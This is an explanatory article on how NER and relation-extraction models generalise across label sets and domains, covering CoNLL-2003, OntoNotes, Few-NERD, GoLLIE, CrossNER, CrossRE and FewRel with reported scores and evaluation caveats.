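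$$z_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x' \in S_k} f(x'), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_k \lVert f(x) - z_k \rVert^2.$$

These formulas don't refer to the training categories, so a few examples are enough to add "enzyme". The method works well only if the encoder places enzymes near each other and away from everything else, which its training may never have required.

Finally, the input can include the label names, with or without definitions. The model writes its answer as text, so it can output any label it is given.

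### Four kinds of label-set change

Two widely used English datasets show how much annotation rules differ. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, describe four types for Reuters news: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *OntoNotes Release 5.0* has 11 types of name and seven types of value, such as dates and amounts of money. Their definitions lead to these labels:

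| Expression | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baghdad | location | geopolitical entity |
| the Alps | location | location |
| Italian | miscellaneous | nationality, religious or political group |
| 1000 Lakes Rally | miscellaneous | event |
| Tuesday | O | date |

Dates are a new category for a model trained on CoNLL-2003. The task's website, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, lists times and quantities as kinds of named entity, but the task leaves them out. OntoNotes annotators label dates, including phrases that don't give a calendar date. In *Consistency in OntoNotes*, jefftk reports that annotators marked "quarterly" as a date in every pass over one *Wall Street Journal* sentence.

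Other changes make the categories finer. Places that all count as locations in CoNLL-2003 are split in OntoNotes into separate types for countries and cities, for natural features, and for buildings and roads. A model trained on CoNLL-2003 and tested on OntoNotes has to make distinctions that its training never required. Finer categories can also overlap with coarse ones. If a test has both "scientist" and "person" as labels, calling Marie Curie a person is true but is marked as an error. Models similarly confuse persons with musical artists in CrossNER.

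The same label can also have different definitions. "Location" includes Baghdad in CoNLL-2003 but excludes it in OntoNotes. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, note that ACE05, another news dataset, counts pronouns as persons, while CoNLL-2003 does not. Under *System response guidelines 1.2*, "Ukrainians" also counts as a person. BBN's annotation scheme took several of its types from the EDT guidelines, but it classes a museum as an organisation, while they class it as a facility. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *EDT Guidelines V2 5 1* also let "geopolitical entity" cover a nation's people, for whom OntoNotes has a separate type. These differences are easy to miss because a scoring program treats the labels as identical. Even a deliberate copy may differ from its source. Maekawa (2018), in *Annotation Guidelines for Named Entities*, adopts all 18 OntoNotes types but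 describes them as "slightly modified for our purpose".

Whether an expression fits any category at all depends on what the labels are for. Ashok and Lipton (2023) point out in *PromptNER* that a scientific journal might want to extract "Theory of General Relativity" while a media company searching political articles might not. NER labels everything left over as O, so the meaning of O changes whenever the other categories do. CoNLL-2003 leaves dates such as "Tuesday" unmarked, so a model trained on it learns that dates are not names and must unlearn this before it can work with OntoNotes, which labels dates. Relation classifiers often have no equivalent of O and must pick a wrong relation when none fits. FewRel 2.0 tests this problem with queries whose correct answer is "none of the above".

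### When a correct reading counts as an error

In the sentence "An Italian firm opened an office in Rome on Tuesday", a model trained on OntoNotes might label "Italian" as a nationality, "Rome" as a geopolitical entity and "Tuesday" as a date, as an OntoNotes annotator would. Under the CoNLL-2003 scheme, "Italian" is miscellaneous, "Rome" is a location and "Tuesday" has no label.

No label matches, so the model's F1 is 0. If the researcher maps nationalities to miscellaneous and geopolitical entities to locations, recall rises to 1 but precision only to 2/3, because the date still counts as a false positive, and F1 is 0.8. Discarding dates as well raises F1 to 1, although the model's predictions are the same in all three cases.

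Mapping labels between datasets can't fix a disagreement about where a name ends. *CleanCoNLL* (2023) compares CoNLL-2003 with AIDA, which links names in the same articles to Wikipedia. CoNLL-2003 marks "Boeing 707" as one name, while AIDA links only "Boeing". Under the strict rule, a model that follows one convention gets no credit for such a name under the other, which lowers both precision and recall.

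Annotators also depart from their own guidelines. MultiNERD, a dataset of Wikipedia text, defines its time type to include years. The annotators did not mark years, but Sainz and colleagues' model followed the definition and marked them, and its F1 for this type was 3.5. Ordinary mistakes are common too. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) corrected the boundaries or type of about 8% of the names in OntoNotes.

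When two datasets follow different labelling guidelines, the generalisation gap between them includes disagreements between annotators as well as failures by the model. Researchers could estimate the annotators' share by having people label a sample of the target text under the source guidelines, then scoring those labels against the target labels. If careful readers reached an F1 of only 80, a model that scored 75 would be just 5 points behind them, and the difference in labelling could account for most of its shortfall.

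### Few-NERD: new labels on the same kind of text

The opposite strategy keeps the source of the text fixed and changes only the labels. *Few-NERD* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2021) made this possible with a dataset of 188,238 Wikipedia sentences containing about 491,700 marked names. It has eight coarse types, such as person and building, divided into 66 fine ones, such as athlete and airport. Two annotators labelled each paragraph independently, and an expert settled the final labels. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 76%, where 100% is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The fine types often depend on context. In "London is the fifth album by the British rock band Jesus Jones", for example, London is a piece of music. Ding and colleagues merged countries, provinces and cities into one type because context alone rarely separates them.

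They split the data in three ways. The supervised split is an ordinary random one, with all 66 types in the training, development and test sets. The other two give each set its own fine types, so every test type is new to the model:

| Split | Types in the training set | Types in the test set | Training sentences | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 35, under person, art, product and miscellaneous | 17, under organisation and location | 99,519 | 44,059 |
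| INTER | about 60% of all fine types, from all eight coarse types | about 20%, from all eight coarse types | 130,112 | 14,007 |

In INTER, a model might train on athletes and politicians and then be tested on scholars. In INTRA, it trains on people and products and is then tested on rivers and sports teams. To check that this difference matters, Ding and colleagues compared BERT's vectors for 100 names of each fine type. Types under the same coarse type usually had more similar vectors than types under different ones.

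A sentence can contain names of both training and test types, so the researchers relabelled any name outside the current set's types as O. Without this step, a model would see test labels during training. In INTRA, however, the model learns from the relabelled training set that "Las Vegas" is not a name. Ashok and Lipton call these labels "actively misleading", which is fair, though CoNLL-2003 also labels dates as O.

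The tests are N-way K-shot. Because one sentence often contains several names, it is hard to collect exactly $K$ examples of each type, so Ding and colleagues allow between $K$ and $2K$. They tested a prototypical network, ProtoBERT, and two methods that copy the label of the single nearest example word. One of these, StructShot, also takes into account how likely one label is to follow another. All of them use BERT, so the F1 scores below are from 2021 systems:

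| Test | ProtoBERT, INTRA | ProtoBERT, INTER | StructShot, INTRA | StructShot, INTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way, 1–2 examples | 20.8 | 38.8 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| 5-way, 5–10 examples | 42.5 | 58.8 | 38.0 | 57.3 |
| 10-way, 1–2 examples | 15.1 | 32.5 | 21.0 | 43.3 |
| 10-way, 5–10 examples | 35.4 | 52.9 | 26.4 | 49.6 |

INTRA scores are consistently 16 to 23 points lower than those on the other split, although both splits use Wikipedia. Changing the labels can therefore lower scores as much as moving from Wikipedia to Reddit or Amazon reviews did in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

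The distance between training and test types probably doesn't explain the whole difference. INTER has 31% more training sentences than INTRA. The two also test different types, and some types are harder than others for any model. In INTRA, all the candidates in a test are organisations or places, so a model may have to tell a sports league from a sports team, while INTER's candidates are more varied. The text also differs somewhat, because the types in a sentence determine which set it belongs to, and sentences about rivers differ in topic from sentences about films.

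ProtoBERT's mistakes on INTER suggest that it has particular trouble telling similar types apart. In the 5-way test with more examples, Ding and colleagues report error rates of 3.9% between types under the same coarse type and 5.4% between types under different ones. About 13 test types are spread over the eight coarse types, so most of the wrong types the model could choose belong to a different coarse type. Errors within a coarse type are therefore more common than the number of types would suggest.

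Fine-grained entity types lower scores even when the model has seen all of them in training. An ordinary BERT classifier reached an F1 of 91.3 on CoNLL-2003 and 89.1 on OntoNotes, but only 67.1 on Few-NERD's supervised split. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of types. The datasets also differ in their texts and annotators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Later systems did much better on INTRA. Ashok and Lipton gave GPT-4 two examples and a definition of what counted as a name, and it scored 72.6 on the 10-way test, against 68.1 for the best earlier system they list. The lead is uncertain because their result varied by about 5.5 points between runs on samples of 500 sentences. A prompted model also never trains on INTRA's training set, so the split no longer controls which labels are new to it, and GPT-4's own training data surely mentioned rivers and sports teams.

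### Do written guidelines help?

Human annotators learn a new label set by reading guidelines. Sainz and colleagues tested whether a model could do the same. Their model, GoLLIE, is a fine-tuned version of Code-LLaMA, a language model for programming. Its input is a short Python program in which each label is a class, with its definition in a comment followed by a few example names. The definition of "Metric", for instance, covers evaluation metrics for AI systems, and the examples include "mean squared error". The model completes the program with a list of the names it finds.

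A model could still ignore the definitions and rely on its memory of each training dataset. To discourage this, the researchers shuffled the labels, randomly removed some, paraphrased the definitions, varied the examples and sometimes replaced a label's name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1". The comparison model was the same Code-LLaMA trained on the same data, but without the guidelines or this added noise.

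The versions with and without guidelines both trained mainly on news and biomedical datasets. On test data from those same datasets, the guidelines made almost no difference to the average F1, which was 73.3 without them and 73.0 with them. Sainz and colleagues explain that a model can infer the conventions from labelled data. The benefit appeared only on the 17 test sets that neither version had trained on, where guidelines raised the average from 42.3 to 55.3. Four of these sets concern events; on the 13 NER sets alone, the average rose from 41.4 to 56.6.

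Most of the improvement seems to come from the guidelines themselves. Removing label dropout, the most useful form of noise, lowered the zero-shot average by only 1.3 points, while removing the example names lowered it by 5.4. However, the guidelines also gave the model some information about the target data, which complicates the claim that the test is zero-shot. When a dataset's guidelines had no examples, the researchers sometimes took frequent names from its training set, and these are likely to recur in the test set. When no guidelines were public, experts wrote them after studying the annotations in the development set.

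The effect varied greatly between labels:

| Dataset and label | F1 without guidelines | F1 with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Film queries: trailer | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| CrossNER literature: writer | 4.2 | 65.1 |
| MultiNERD: media | 13.6 | 69.1 |
| CrossNER politics: political party | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| CrossNER science: scientist | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| CrossNER AI: miscellaneous | 1.1 | 5.2 |

Guidelines helped most where a label's name is ambiguous but its definition is clear. "Media" in MultiNERD, for example, covers films, books, songs and fictional characters, which is hard to guess from the word. Guidelines helped much less where the model had learned a different label in training. Political parties are common in the news datasets, which label them as organisations, and GoLLIE often continued to do the same. It also continued to label scientists as persons. A definition such as "not in any other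 category" gives a model very little information.

Sainz and colleagues also scored labels that occur in the training data separately from labels that don't. Without guidelines, F1 averaged 41.2 on seen labels and 31.6 on unseen ones. GoLLIE averaged 54.6 and 47.5, and a larger, 34-billion-parameter version narrowed the difference to about three points. The comparison is rough because some datasets contain only one of the two groups, and a "seen" label may be defined differently in the test data. A later metric, Familiarity, measures how similar the training and test labels are instead of sorting labels into seen and unseen.

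### Guideline-following since 2025

The *GoLLIE* paper recommended training on more varied label sets. *GuideX* (2025) produces them automatically. A language model infers a set of categories from each document, writes guidelines for them and extracts matching examples, which become synthetic training data.

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) put existing guidelines straight into prompts for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models and tested them on three biomedical NER datasets. They report that the guidelines improved the annotations and that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did better than non-reasoning models from the same families. Smaller models that they ran locally followed the guidelines unreliably, and they left these models out of the main experiments.

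Kim and colleagues also revised the guidelines. A model annotates ten documents, a program compares its answers with the dataset's labels, and a model drafts a new rule for the most frequent type of disagreement. The cycle repeats until F1 stops rising. The final score comes from a separate set of 100 documents. In one case, the model missed conditions in lists, such as "anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash" after "patients with". The new rule was to mark each item as a disease. Revising the guidelines improved the results, though Kim and colleagues still see substantial room for more progress.

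These experiments make it hard to blame poor scores on the models alone, since human guidelines leave out conventions that annotators learn through practice. Fitting the rules to a dataset's labels is also risky, because the labels may be wrong. On MultiNERD, the procedure would probably add a rule against marking years, and F1 would rise even though the original definition includes years.

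## How was CrossNER built, and what did it show?

Few-NERD changes the entity types but takes all its text from Wikipedia. CrossNER changes both the text and the types, as usually happens in a move from news to a specialised subject. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) built CrossNER because they had two complaints about how researchers tested transfer between domains.

Most earlier studies trained a model on the Reuters articles of CoNLL-2003 and tested it on Twitter posts, biomedical text or CBS SciTech News. Liu and colleagues objected that the new text was either too close to Reuters or had no definite subject. SciTech News is also news, and tweets can be about anything. OntoNotes has both problems, since its newswire and broadcast news are similar and its web text covers any topic. They also objected that, outside biomedicine, the target datasets mostly labelled general types such as person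 and location, whereas someone processing political text would also want elections and parties. They knew of only two datasets with a narrow subject and entity types specific to it. One was biomedical, and the other, CORD-NER on COVID-19, was labelled by models instead of people.

### From Wikipedia categories to labelled sentences

Liu and colleagues chose five subjects and collected the Wikipedia pages in each subject's category and subcategories, so the politics corpus includes pages on political organisations and political cultures. They then sampled sentences from each corpus for labelling.

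A program made the first pass by looking names up in the DBpedia Ontology, a database that sorts 3.64 million entities into 320 classes. The researchers also marked every hyperlinked phrase, because linked phrases in Wikipedia are often names. One annotator then corrected and completed the labels, a second checked the first one's work for mistakes, and an expert made the final decision. The annotators had trained by looking for errors in 100 sentences that the experts had labelled.

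The program labelled 63.64% of the hyperlinked entities. The first annotators' corrections came to 73.33% of the same total, which is more than the program labelled, so they must include names it missed. People therefore did most of the labelling, and the labels are not just a copy of DBpedia. The second annotators flagged 8.59% of entities as possibly wrong, and the experts changed 8.57% of all annotations.

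The second annotator started from the first one's answers, so these last two figures don't measure how often two people working independently would disagree. In Few-NERD, both annotators did work independently. *CrossRE* (Bassignana and Plank, 2022), which added relations to CrossNER's sentences and corrected the names in the process, gives some idea of the remaining disagreement. On a sample of 72 sentences, 12 of them from Reuters, its two annotators' versions of the names had F1 scores of 90.8 and 91.8 against the original labels and 94.4 against each other. These annotators also began from existing labels, and they revised only names that took part in a relation, so independent annotators would probably agree less. Even a very good model might therefore score no higher than the low 90s on CrossNER.

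The finished dataset has between 9 and 17 entity types per domain:

| Domain | Unlabelled corpus (million tokens) | Training sentences | Development sentences | Test sentences | Types | Examples of specialised types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 177 | 200 | 541 | 651 | 9 | politician, political party, election |
| Natural science | 99 | 200 | 450 | 543 | 17 | scientist, enzyme, astronomical object |
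| Music | 195 | 100 | 380 | 456 | 13 | musical artist, band, album |
| Literature | 177 | 100 | 400 | 416 | 12 | writer, book, poem |
| Artificial intelligence (AI) | 5.2 | 100 | 350 | 431 | 14 | researcher, algorithm, metrics |

Liu and colleagues kept the training sets small to find out how quickly a model could adapt to a new subject. Under their rules, annotators label only the longer name when one name contains another, so "Fellow of the Royal Society" is an award and "Royal Society" inside it gets no label. When two types fit, annotators use the narrower one, so they never label a politician as a "person".

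To check that the domains differ, the researchers compared the 5,000 most frequent words in each labelled dataset, leaving out function words such as "the", and found generally small overlaps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of 5,000 words from roughly a thousand sentences probably includes many that occur only once or twice, and two samples of the same domain would also differ in those. When the researchers instead compared the 50,000 most frequent words in 150,000 paragraphs from each unlabelled corpus, the overlaps were larger, exceeding 60% between literature and politics and between literature and music. A useful baseline would have been the overlap between two samples of one domain, like the comparison Søgaard and colleagues made between two sections of a single corpus.

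### Three training settings and extra pretraining

Liu and colleagues took CoNLL-2003 as the source domain, with 14,987 labelled training sentences from Reuters. They trained BERT in three ways:

- on the 100 or 200 target sentences alone;
- on CoNLL-2003 first and then on the target sentences;
- on both together, with the target sentences repeated, usually 100 times, so that the news did not swamp them.

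CrossNER also combined each setting with domain-adaptive pretraining, which continues a model's pretraining on unlabelled text from the target domain before fine-tuning. This needs no annotators, and such text is easy to find for many subjects.

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, had tested the idea on RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT. They continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, and then fine-tuned it on two classification tasks per domain:

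| Task | RoBERTa | After pretraining on the task's domain | After pretraining on an unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Purpose of a citation in a computer science paper | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Topic of a news article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

The last column tests whether any extra text helps. On six of the eight tasks, the unrelated text lowered the score or left it unchanged. The benefit of in-domain text tended to be larger for scientific text, which shares less vocabulary with RoBERTa's pretraining data than news does. The twelve-point gain on citations is imprecise because that test set has only 139 examples. Gururangan and colleagues also continued pretraining on only the task's own unlabelled training text. This is far less text, but the results were often as good.

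Liu and colleagues changed both the pretraining text and the pretraining task. BERT's standard pretraining selects 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and trains the model to predict the originals. Because tokens are chosen one by one, half a name often stays visible, and "San" is easy to guess when the next word is "Francisco". The researchers therefore moved isolated hidden positions next to other hidden positions, so that the model has to predict whole stretches of text. They call this span-level masking.

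CrossNER compares four versions of each domain's corpus. The domain-level corpus contains all the text collected for that domain. The entity-level corpus keeps only sentences with several entities listed in DBpedia, which reduces the music corpus from 195 million tokens to 96 million. The task-level corpus keeps sentences with specialised entities, such as bands or albums, which leaves 26 million tokens for music. The integrated corpus combines the entity-level text with two copies of the task-level text.

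### What the scores say about transfer

The F1 scores below are averages over three runs of BERT-based systems from 2020. "Extra pretraining" means the best version, which used span-level masking on the integrated corpus.

| Training | Politics | Science | Music | Literature | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 66.56 | 63.73 | 66.59 | 59.95 | 50.37 | 61.44 |
| CoNLL-2003, then target | 68.71 | 64.94 | 68.30 | 63.63 | 58.88 | 64.89 |
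| Both together | 68.85 | 65.03 | 67.59 | 62.57 | 58.57 | 64.52 |
| Target data only, extra pretraining | 70.45 | 67.59 | 73.39 | 64.96 | 56.36 | 66.55 |
| CoNLL-2003, then target, extra pretraining | 72.05 | 68.78 | 75.71 | 69.04 | 62.56 | 69.63 |
| Both together, extra pretraining | 72.76 | 68.28 | 74.30 | 65.18 | 63.07 | 68.72 |

Training on labelled news first raised the average across the five subjects by 3.45 points. About half of the total gain came from AI, which improved by 8.5 points, while natural science improved by only 1.2. Extra pretraining on unlabelled text about the target subject, without labelled news, gave a higher average (66.55) than training on 15,000 labelled news sentences without extra pretraining (64.89).

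The best method scored 4.74 points higher than ordinary training on CoNLL-2003 and then on the target domain. Continued pretraining on the whole domain-level corpus, masking individual tokens, accounts for 2.06 of those points. Switching to the integrated corpus added another 1.34, and masking spans instead of individual tokens added 1.34 more. The task-level corpora contain only selected text and are 4% to 13% of the size of the full ones, yet pretraining on them gave an average score of 66.71, compared with 66.95 for the full corpora. Small differences like this one could be chance, since the paper reports no spread for its three runs.

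Extra pretraining also raised the average score of the best published model at the time, by Jia and Zhang, from 66.55 to 68.71. DBpedia was not essential for selecting the pretraining text. Selecting sentences with a trained NER model instead gave a best average of 69.73.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of labelled training sentences in the music domain. All the scores fell as the number shrank, and the task became extremely difficult with about ten sentences. Training first on CoNLL-2003 helped more when target data was scarce, adding about 10 F1 points with 40 or fewer target sentences, compared with 1.7 points with the full 100. Training on both datasets together worked less well with very few target sentences, perhaps because the news data still dominated. Extra pretraining also needed a reasonable amount of text, as 1% of the integrated music corpus, or about 1.5 million tokens,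 brought little improvement.

### Musicians and other people

CoNLL-2003 and CrossNER's music domain both have a "person" type, but the definitions differ. In CoNLL-2003 it covers everyone. In the music domain, singers, composers, songwriters and others who work in music are "musical artists", and "person" is for anyone left over. Bands are likewise separate from other organisations. Scores for individual types show how training on news interacts with this change:

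| Type | Names in the test set | Target data only | CoNLL-2003, then target | CoNLL-2003, then target, extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 343 | 67.82 | 78.47 | 80.54 |
| Organisation | 207 | 59.36 | 69.70 | 75.16 |
| Song | 227 | 26.57 | 42.04 | 58.67 |
| Band | 462 | 71.65 | 68.45 | 82.72 |
| Musical artist | 515 | 80.71 | 76.75 | 84.58 |
| Person | 79 | 7.97 | 10.15 | 12.59 |

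News training helped with locations and organisations, which CoNLL-2003 also labels. It helped with songs too, possibly because the model had learned to find where a name begins and ends. However, it lowered F1 by 4.0 points on musical artists and 3.2 points on bands. The model had learned from thousands of Reuters sentences to label a singer as a person and a band as an organisation, and the music training set has only 104 artists and 125 bands to correct this. Extra pretraining raised both scores a lot, but F1 was still slightly higher without the news training, at 85.70 on artists and 83.03 on bands.

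The model also made the opposite mistake. Liu and colleagues report that their best model labelled 84.81% of the "person" entities as artists, or 67 of the 79 in the test set. This happened because the training sentences contain 104 artists and only 15 other people, which makes "musical artist" the safer guess when the context is unclear. It is also a good guess on the test set, where 515 of the 594 people are artists. A model that found every person's name and labelled them all as artists would have an F1 of 92.9 on artists and 0 on persons.

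This failure barely affects the average score. The 79 persons make up 2.4% of the names in the music test set, so correcting all 67 mistakes would add only about two points to the domain's F1.

Both errors occur because one type is nested inside another. Places and people usually appear in different contexts, so a model can learn to tell them apart from the surrounding words. Telling a "musical artist" from a "person" depends on knowing someone's profession, which the sentence may not mention. In an example from the dataset's literature domain, a "Charles" spent time outdoors and read the novels of Tobias Smollett. The correct label is "writer", because this is evidently Charles Dickens, but the description doesn't mention that he wrote anything. If "musical artist" and "person" counted as the same type, the 67 errors would disappear. These errors show that the model has trouble with the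 labelling scheme, so they are poor evidence that it cannot read articles about music.

In the politics domain, the proportions also change between the training and test sets. Politicians make up 96% of the people in the training set (359 politicians and 14 others), but 58% of those in the test set (485 and 354). A model that learned the training proportions would use the label "politician" far too often on the test set. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Because the shift is within the target domain, some of the errors on politics may have nothing to do with the move from news.

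Researchers were still working on these mix-ups in September 2026. *Mitigating Entity Type Confusion in Cross-Domain NER* (2026) addresses them in the same setting as CrossNER, with much less labelled data in the target domain than in the source domain.

### What the design leaves open

CrossNER measures how well a model adapts to a new domain with a small amount of labelled data, so it doesn't report a generalisation gap. Every BERT model in the main comparison trained on labelled sentences from the target domain, because a model trained only on CoNLL-2003 can't predict entity types such as "election" or "enzyme".

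The models also relied on more labelled data than the 100 or 200 training sentences. Liu and colleagues decided when to stop training by using a development set of 350 to 541 labelled sentences per domain. Someone with a real shortage of labels wouldn't have those sentences, or would use most of them for training.

*YoNER* (2026), which presents a dataset for Yorùbá, has the more direct design. In one experiment, it fine-tunes models on news and tests them on other domains without further training. The best model overall had an F1 of 88.0 on news, 77.9 on Wikipedia, 77.2 on the Bible, 59.1 on blogs and 50.7 on text about films. The generalisation gap was therefore about 10 points for Wikipedia and 37 for films, although the scores for blogs and films are the least precise because those domains have the fewest labelled names.

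It is also hard to tell how much of the shortfall on CrossNER comes from the change of domain. Liu and colleagues took the best average score, 69.63, as a sign that the field needed better cross-domain models, but their main results include no model trained on plenty of labelled target-domain data. Without that comparison, the score could be low because transfer from news works badly, because 17 overlapping types are hard for any model, or because 100 sentences are too few to learn the types from.

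More recent work suggests that the shortage of labels was a large part of the problem. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model 100 labelled sentences from each domain and had it label 2,000 more. They then trained a BERT-based model on the result. It averaged over 84, more than 5 points above the 79.44 that the large model reached with the same 100 examples. A BERT-based model can evidently do much better than 70 on this test if it has enough examples. However, this result doesn't isolate the effect of having more target data, because the labels also reflect what the large model had learned elsewhere. Human labels might give a higher or lower score.

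CrossNER's five domains all come from Wikipedia, which Bassignana and Plank list as a limitation of their own dataset because it inherits the same source. Encyclopaedia articles have much the same tone and sentence structure whether they are about chemistry or poetry, so CrossNER doesn't test how well a model handles chat messages or contracts. BERT's pretraining data also included English Wikipedia. In this experiment, BERT had therefore been trained on the supposedly foreign kind of text before fine-tuning began, and only the labelled data came from elsewhere. This probably makes adaptation easier than it would be for a kind of text absent from BERT's pretraining data.

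Domain-adaptive pretraining may also have exposed the model to the test sentences, though without their labels. The researchers drew the labelled sentences from the same corpora they used for this pretraining, and they don't mention removing the test sentences. The effect is probably small for music, which has 456 test sentences in a corpus of almost 10 million.

*URA-NER* (2026) describes a method for NER with little labelled data. The method retrieves information about entities from Wikipedia and includes it in a language model's input. On CrossNER, this search could return the article that a test sentence came from. Retrieval is a reasonable way to build a useful system, but a good result on CrossNER would be little evidence of how well the method handles subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

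Comparing scores across years also needs some care. On 5 January 2021, about a month after the paper appeared, Liu and colleagues announced in the dataset's repository that they had fixed several annotation errors. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Effective Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, 2022), reports the same scores as the paper. If the original experiments used the uncorrected labels, later systems have been evaluated on a slightly different test from the one used for the 2020 scores.

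### CrossRE: one label set for six domains

CrossNER gives each domain its own types, so the effects of the text and the labels are hard to separate. Bassignana and Plank avoided this in CrossRE by labelling the relations between names with the same 17 types in every domain. They took the sentences from CrossNER's five domains and from CoNLL-2003. The types are broad, such as *part-of*, *role*, *artifact* (something concrete that a person made) and *win-defeat*. A pair of names can have more than one type. For example, Tony Abbott's relation to the 2019 Australian election is both *temporal* and *win-defeat*.

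The dataset has 5,265 sentences and 18,608 related pairs. A linguist did most of the labelling, after five official trial rounds in which she and a language-processing expert labelled the same sentences and then revised the guidelines. In the last round, they agreed on which pairs were related with an F1 of 94.2. For pairs that both had marked, they agreed on the type of relation with a macro-F1 of 86.7. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each type, so rare types count as much as common ones. The whole process took seven months and cost about $19,000, or roughly a dollar per relation, which helps explain why datasets like this are small.

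The domains share a label set, but the label frequencies differ. *General-affiliation*, which links songs and musicians to genres, makes up 27.5% of the labels in music and 1.5% in news. *Role* makes up 37.4% in politics and 10.3% in AI.

Bassignana and Plank first trained and tested a BERT classifier on each domain separately, so the first results were not cross-domain, despite the dataset's name. The classifier was given the related pairs already marked. Its micro-F1, which counts every pair equally, ranged from 40.1 in natural science to 76.0 in music. Its macro-F1 averaged only 28.3, because many types have very few training examples and the model never learned them.

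Bassignana, Ginter and colleagues (2023), in *Silver Syntax Pre-training for Cross-Domain Relation Extraction*, later ran the missing comparison. They trained a BERT model on each domain and tested it on all six. The model also had to recognise pairs with no relation, which is a harder task and makes the macro-F1 scores much lower:

| Trained on | News | Politics | Science | Music | Literature | AI |
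|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | **10.98** | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Politics | 16.07 | **11.30** | 6.74 | 7.24 | 7.29 | 5.54 |
| Science | 6.54 | 5.95 | **8.57** | 7.13 | 6.65 | 7.29 |
| Music | 3.99 | 9.91 | 9.22 | **19.01** | 10.43 | 8.53 |
| Literature | 11.30 | 9.60 | 9.79 | 12.49 | **17.17** | 9.79 |
| AI | 6.58 | 7.42 | 11.03 | 7.11 | 6.15 | **15.57** |

The in-domain scores, in bold, average 13.8, and the cross-domain scores average 7.2. Some of this gap comes from the news data, which have a different source and only 175 training relations, compared with at least 350 in every other domain. Without news, the averages are 14.3 and 8.3, so changing the topic within Wikipedia, with the same label set, lowered the score by about two fifths. This partly answers the worry that CrossNER's domains are too similar to reveal anything, though label frequencies change along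 with the topic.

The table also has cases where training in another domain works better. The model trained on politics scored 16.1 on news, five points more than the model trained on news. On natural science, the models trained on AI, literature and music all beat the one trained on science. Politics has almost three times as many training relations as news, and both domains have many *role* relations, so a larger and reasonably similar training set can make up for the difference in domain. In such data, a small or even negative gap between in-domain and cross-domain scores doesn't show that a model generalises well, because its in-domain score may be low for lack of training examples.

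In their 2023 experiment, Bassignana and colleagues mainly tested a low-effort remedy. They first trained the model to predict grammatical links between words, such as subject and object, using labels from an automatic parser. The average score rose for five of the six training domains, by a mean of 0.71 points, but fell for news. Across all six, the mean gain was only about 0.4 points.

*How to Encode Domain Information in Relation Classification* (2024) introduces CrossRE 2.0, a larger version of CrossRE that balances the amount of data across domains. A single model is trained on all six domains, with a marker at the start of each input naming the domain. The marker raised macro-F1 by more than 2 points, and the relations that gained most were generic ones such as *part-of*, whose interpretation varies between domains. In music, for example, *part-of* can link a song to an album, while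 in AI it can link a task to a field. The improvement suggests that the same label can follow different rules in different domains, and that a model could mistake those differences for contradictions if it isn't told which domain it is reading.

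## How was FewRel 2.0 built, and what did it show?

CrossRE uses the same relations in every domain, so a model can learn them before the test. In FewRel 2.0, every test relation is new to the model, which has to learn it from one or five example sentences. In the cross-domain test, the training sentences come from Wikipedia and the test sentences come from biomedical literature.

### The original FewRel

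Han, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built the original dataset, FewRel 1.0, by distant supervision, which uses a database of facts to label text automatically. The database, Wikidata, records that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so any Wikipedia sentence that mentions both becomes a candidate example of *capital of*. Many candidates are wrong, because a sentence can mention Warsaw and Poland without expressing that relation. At least two annotators therefore checked each sentence, and a third decided where they disagreed.

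For each relation, the researchers kept only one sentence per pair of names, because a model might otherwise memorise pairs instead of using the text. They dropped relations with fewer than 700 correct sentences, which left 105, and kept the 100 on which annotators agreed most. This gave 70,000 sentences, 700 for each relation. The relations are split into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, with no overlap.

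The test uses the N-way K-shot format and consists of many small problems called episodes. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, a program randomly draws five of the 20 test relations and one labelled sentence for each, which together form the support set. It then draws another sentence, the query, and the model must identify which of the five relations it expresses. For example, the support set might include "London is the capital of the U.K." and a sentence about Newton's presidency of the Royal Society, labelled *member of*. If the query is about Euler's election to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the answer is *member of*. A model's score is its accuracy across episodes.

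Human readers scored 92.22% on 5-way 1-shot episodes and 85.88% on 10-way ones, while the best model in the 2018 paper scored 69.20% and 56.44%. By February 2019, a BERT-based model called Matching the Blanks had reached 93.86% and 89.20%, according to the leaderboard on *Welcome to FewRel*, a website from THUNLP, a language-processing group at Tsinghua University.

The model's higher score doesn't mean that it understood relations better than people do, because it had trained on 44,800 labelled sentences from the same source, while the human readers saw one example of each relation and weren't told its name. The human 5-way score also has a reported spread of 5.53 points, more than the model's lead. Even so, FewRel 1.0 had little room left to separate good models from better ones. *FewRel 2.0* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) added two difficulties, a new domain and queries that fit none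 of the relations on offer.

### A biomedical test set

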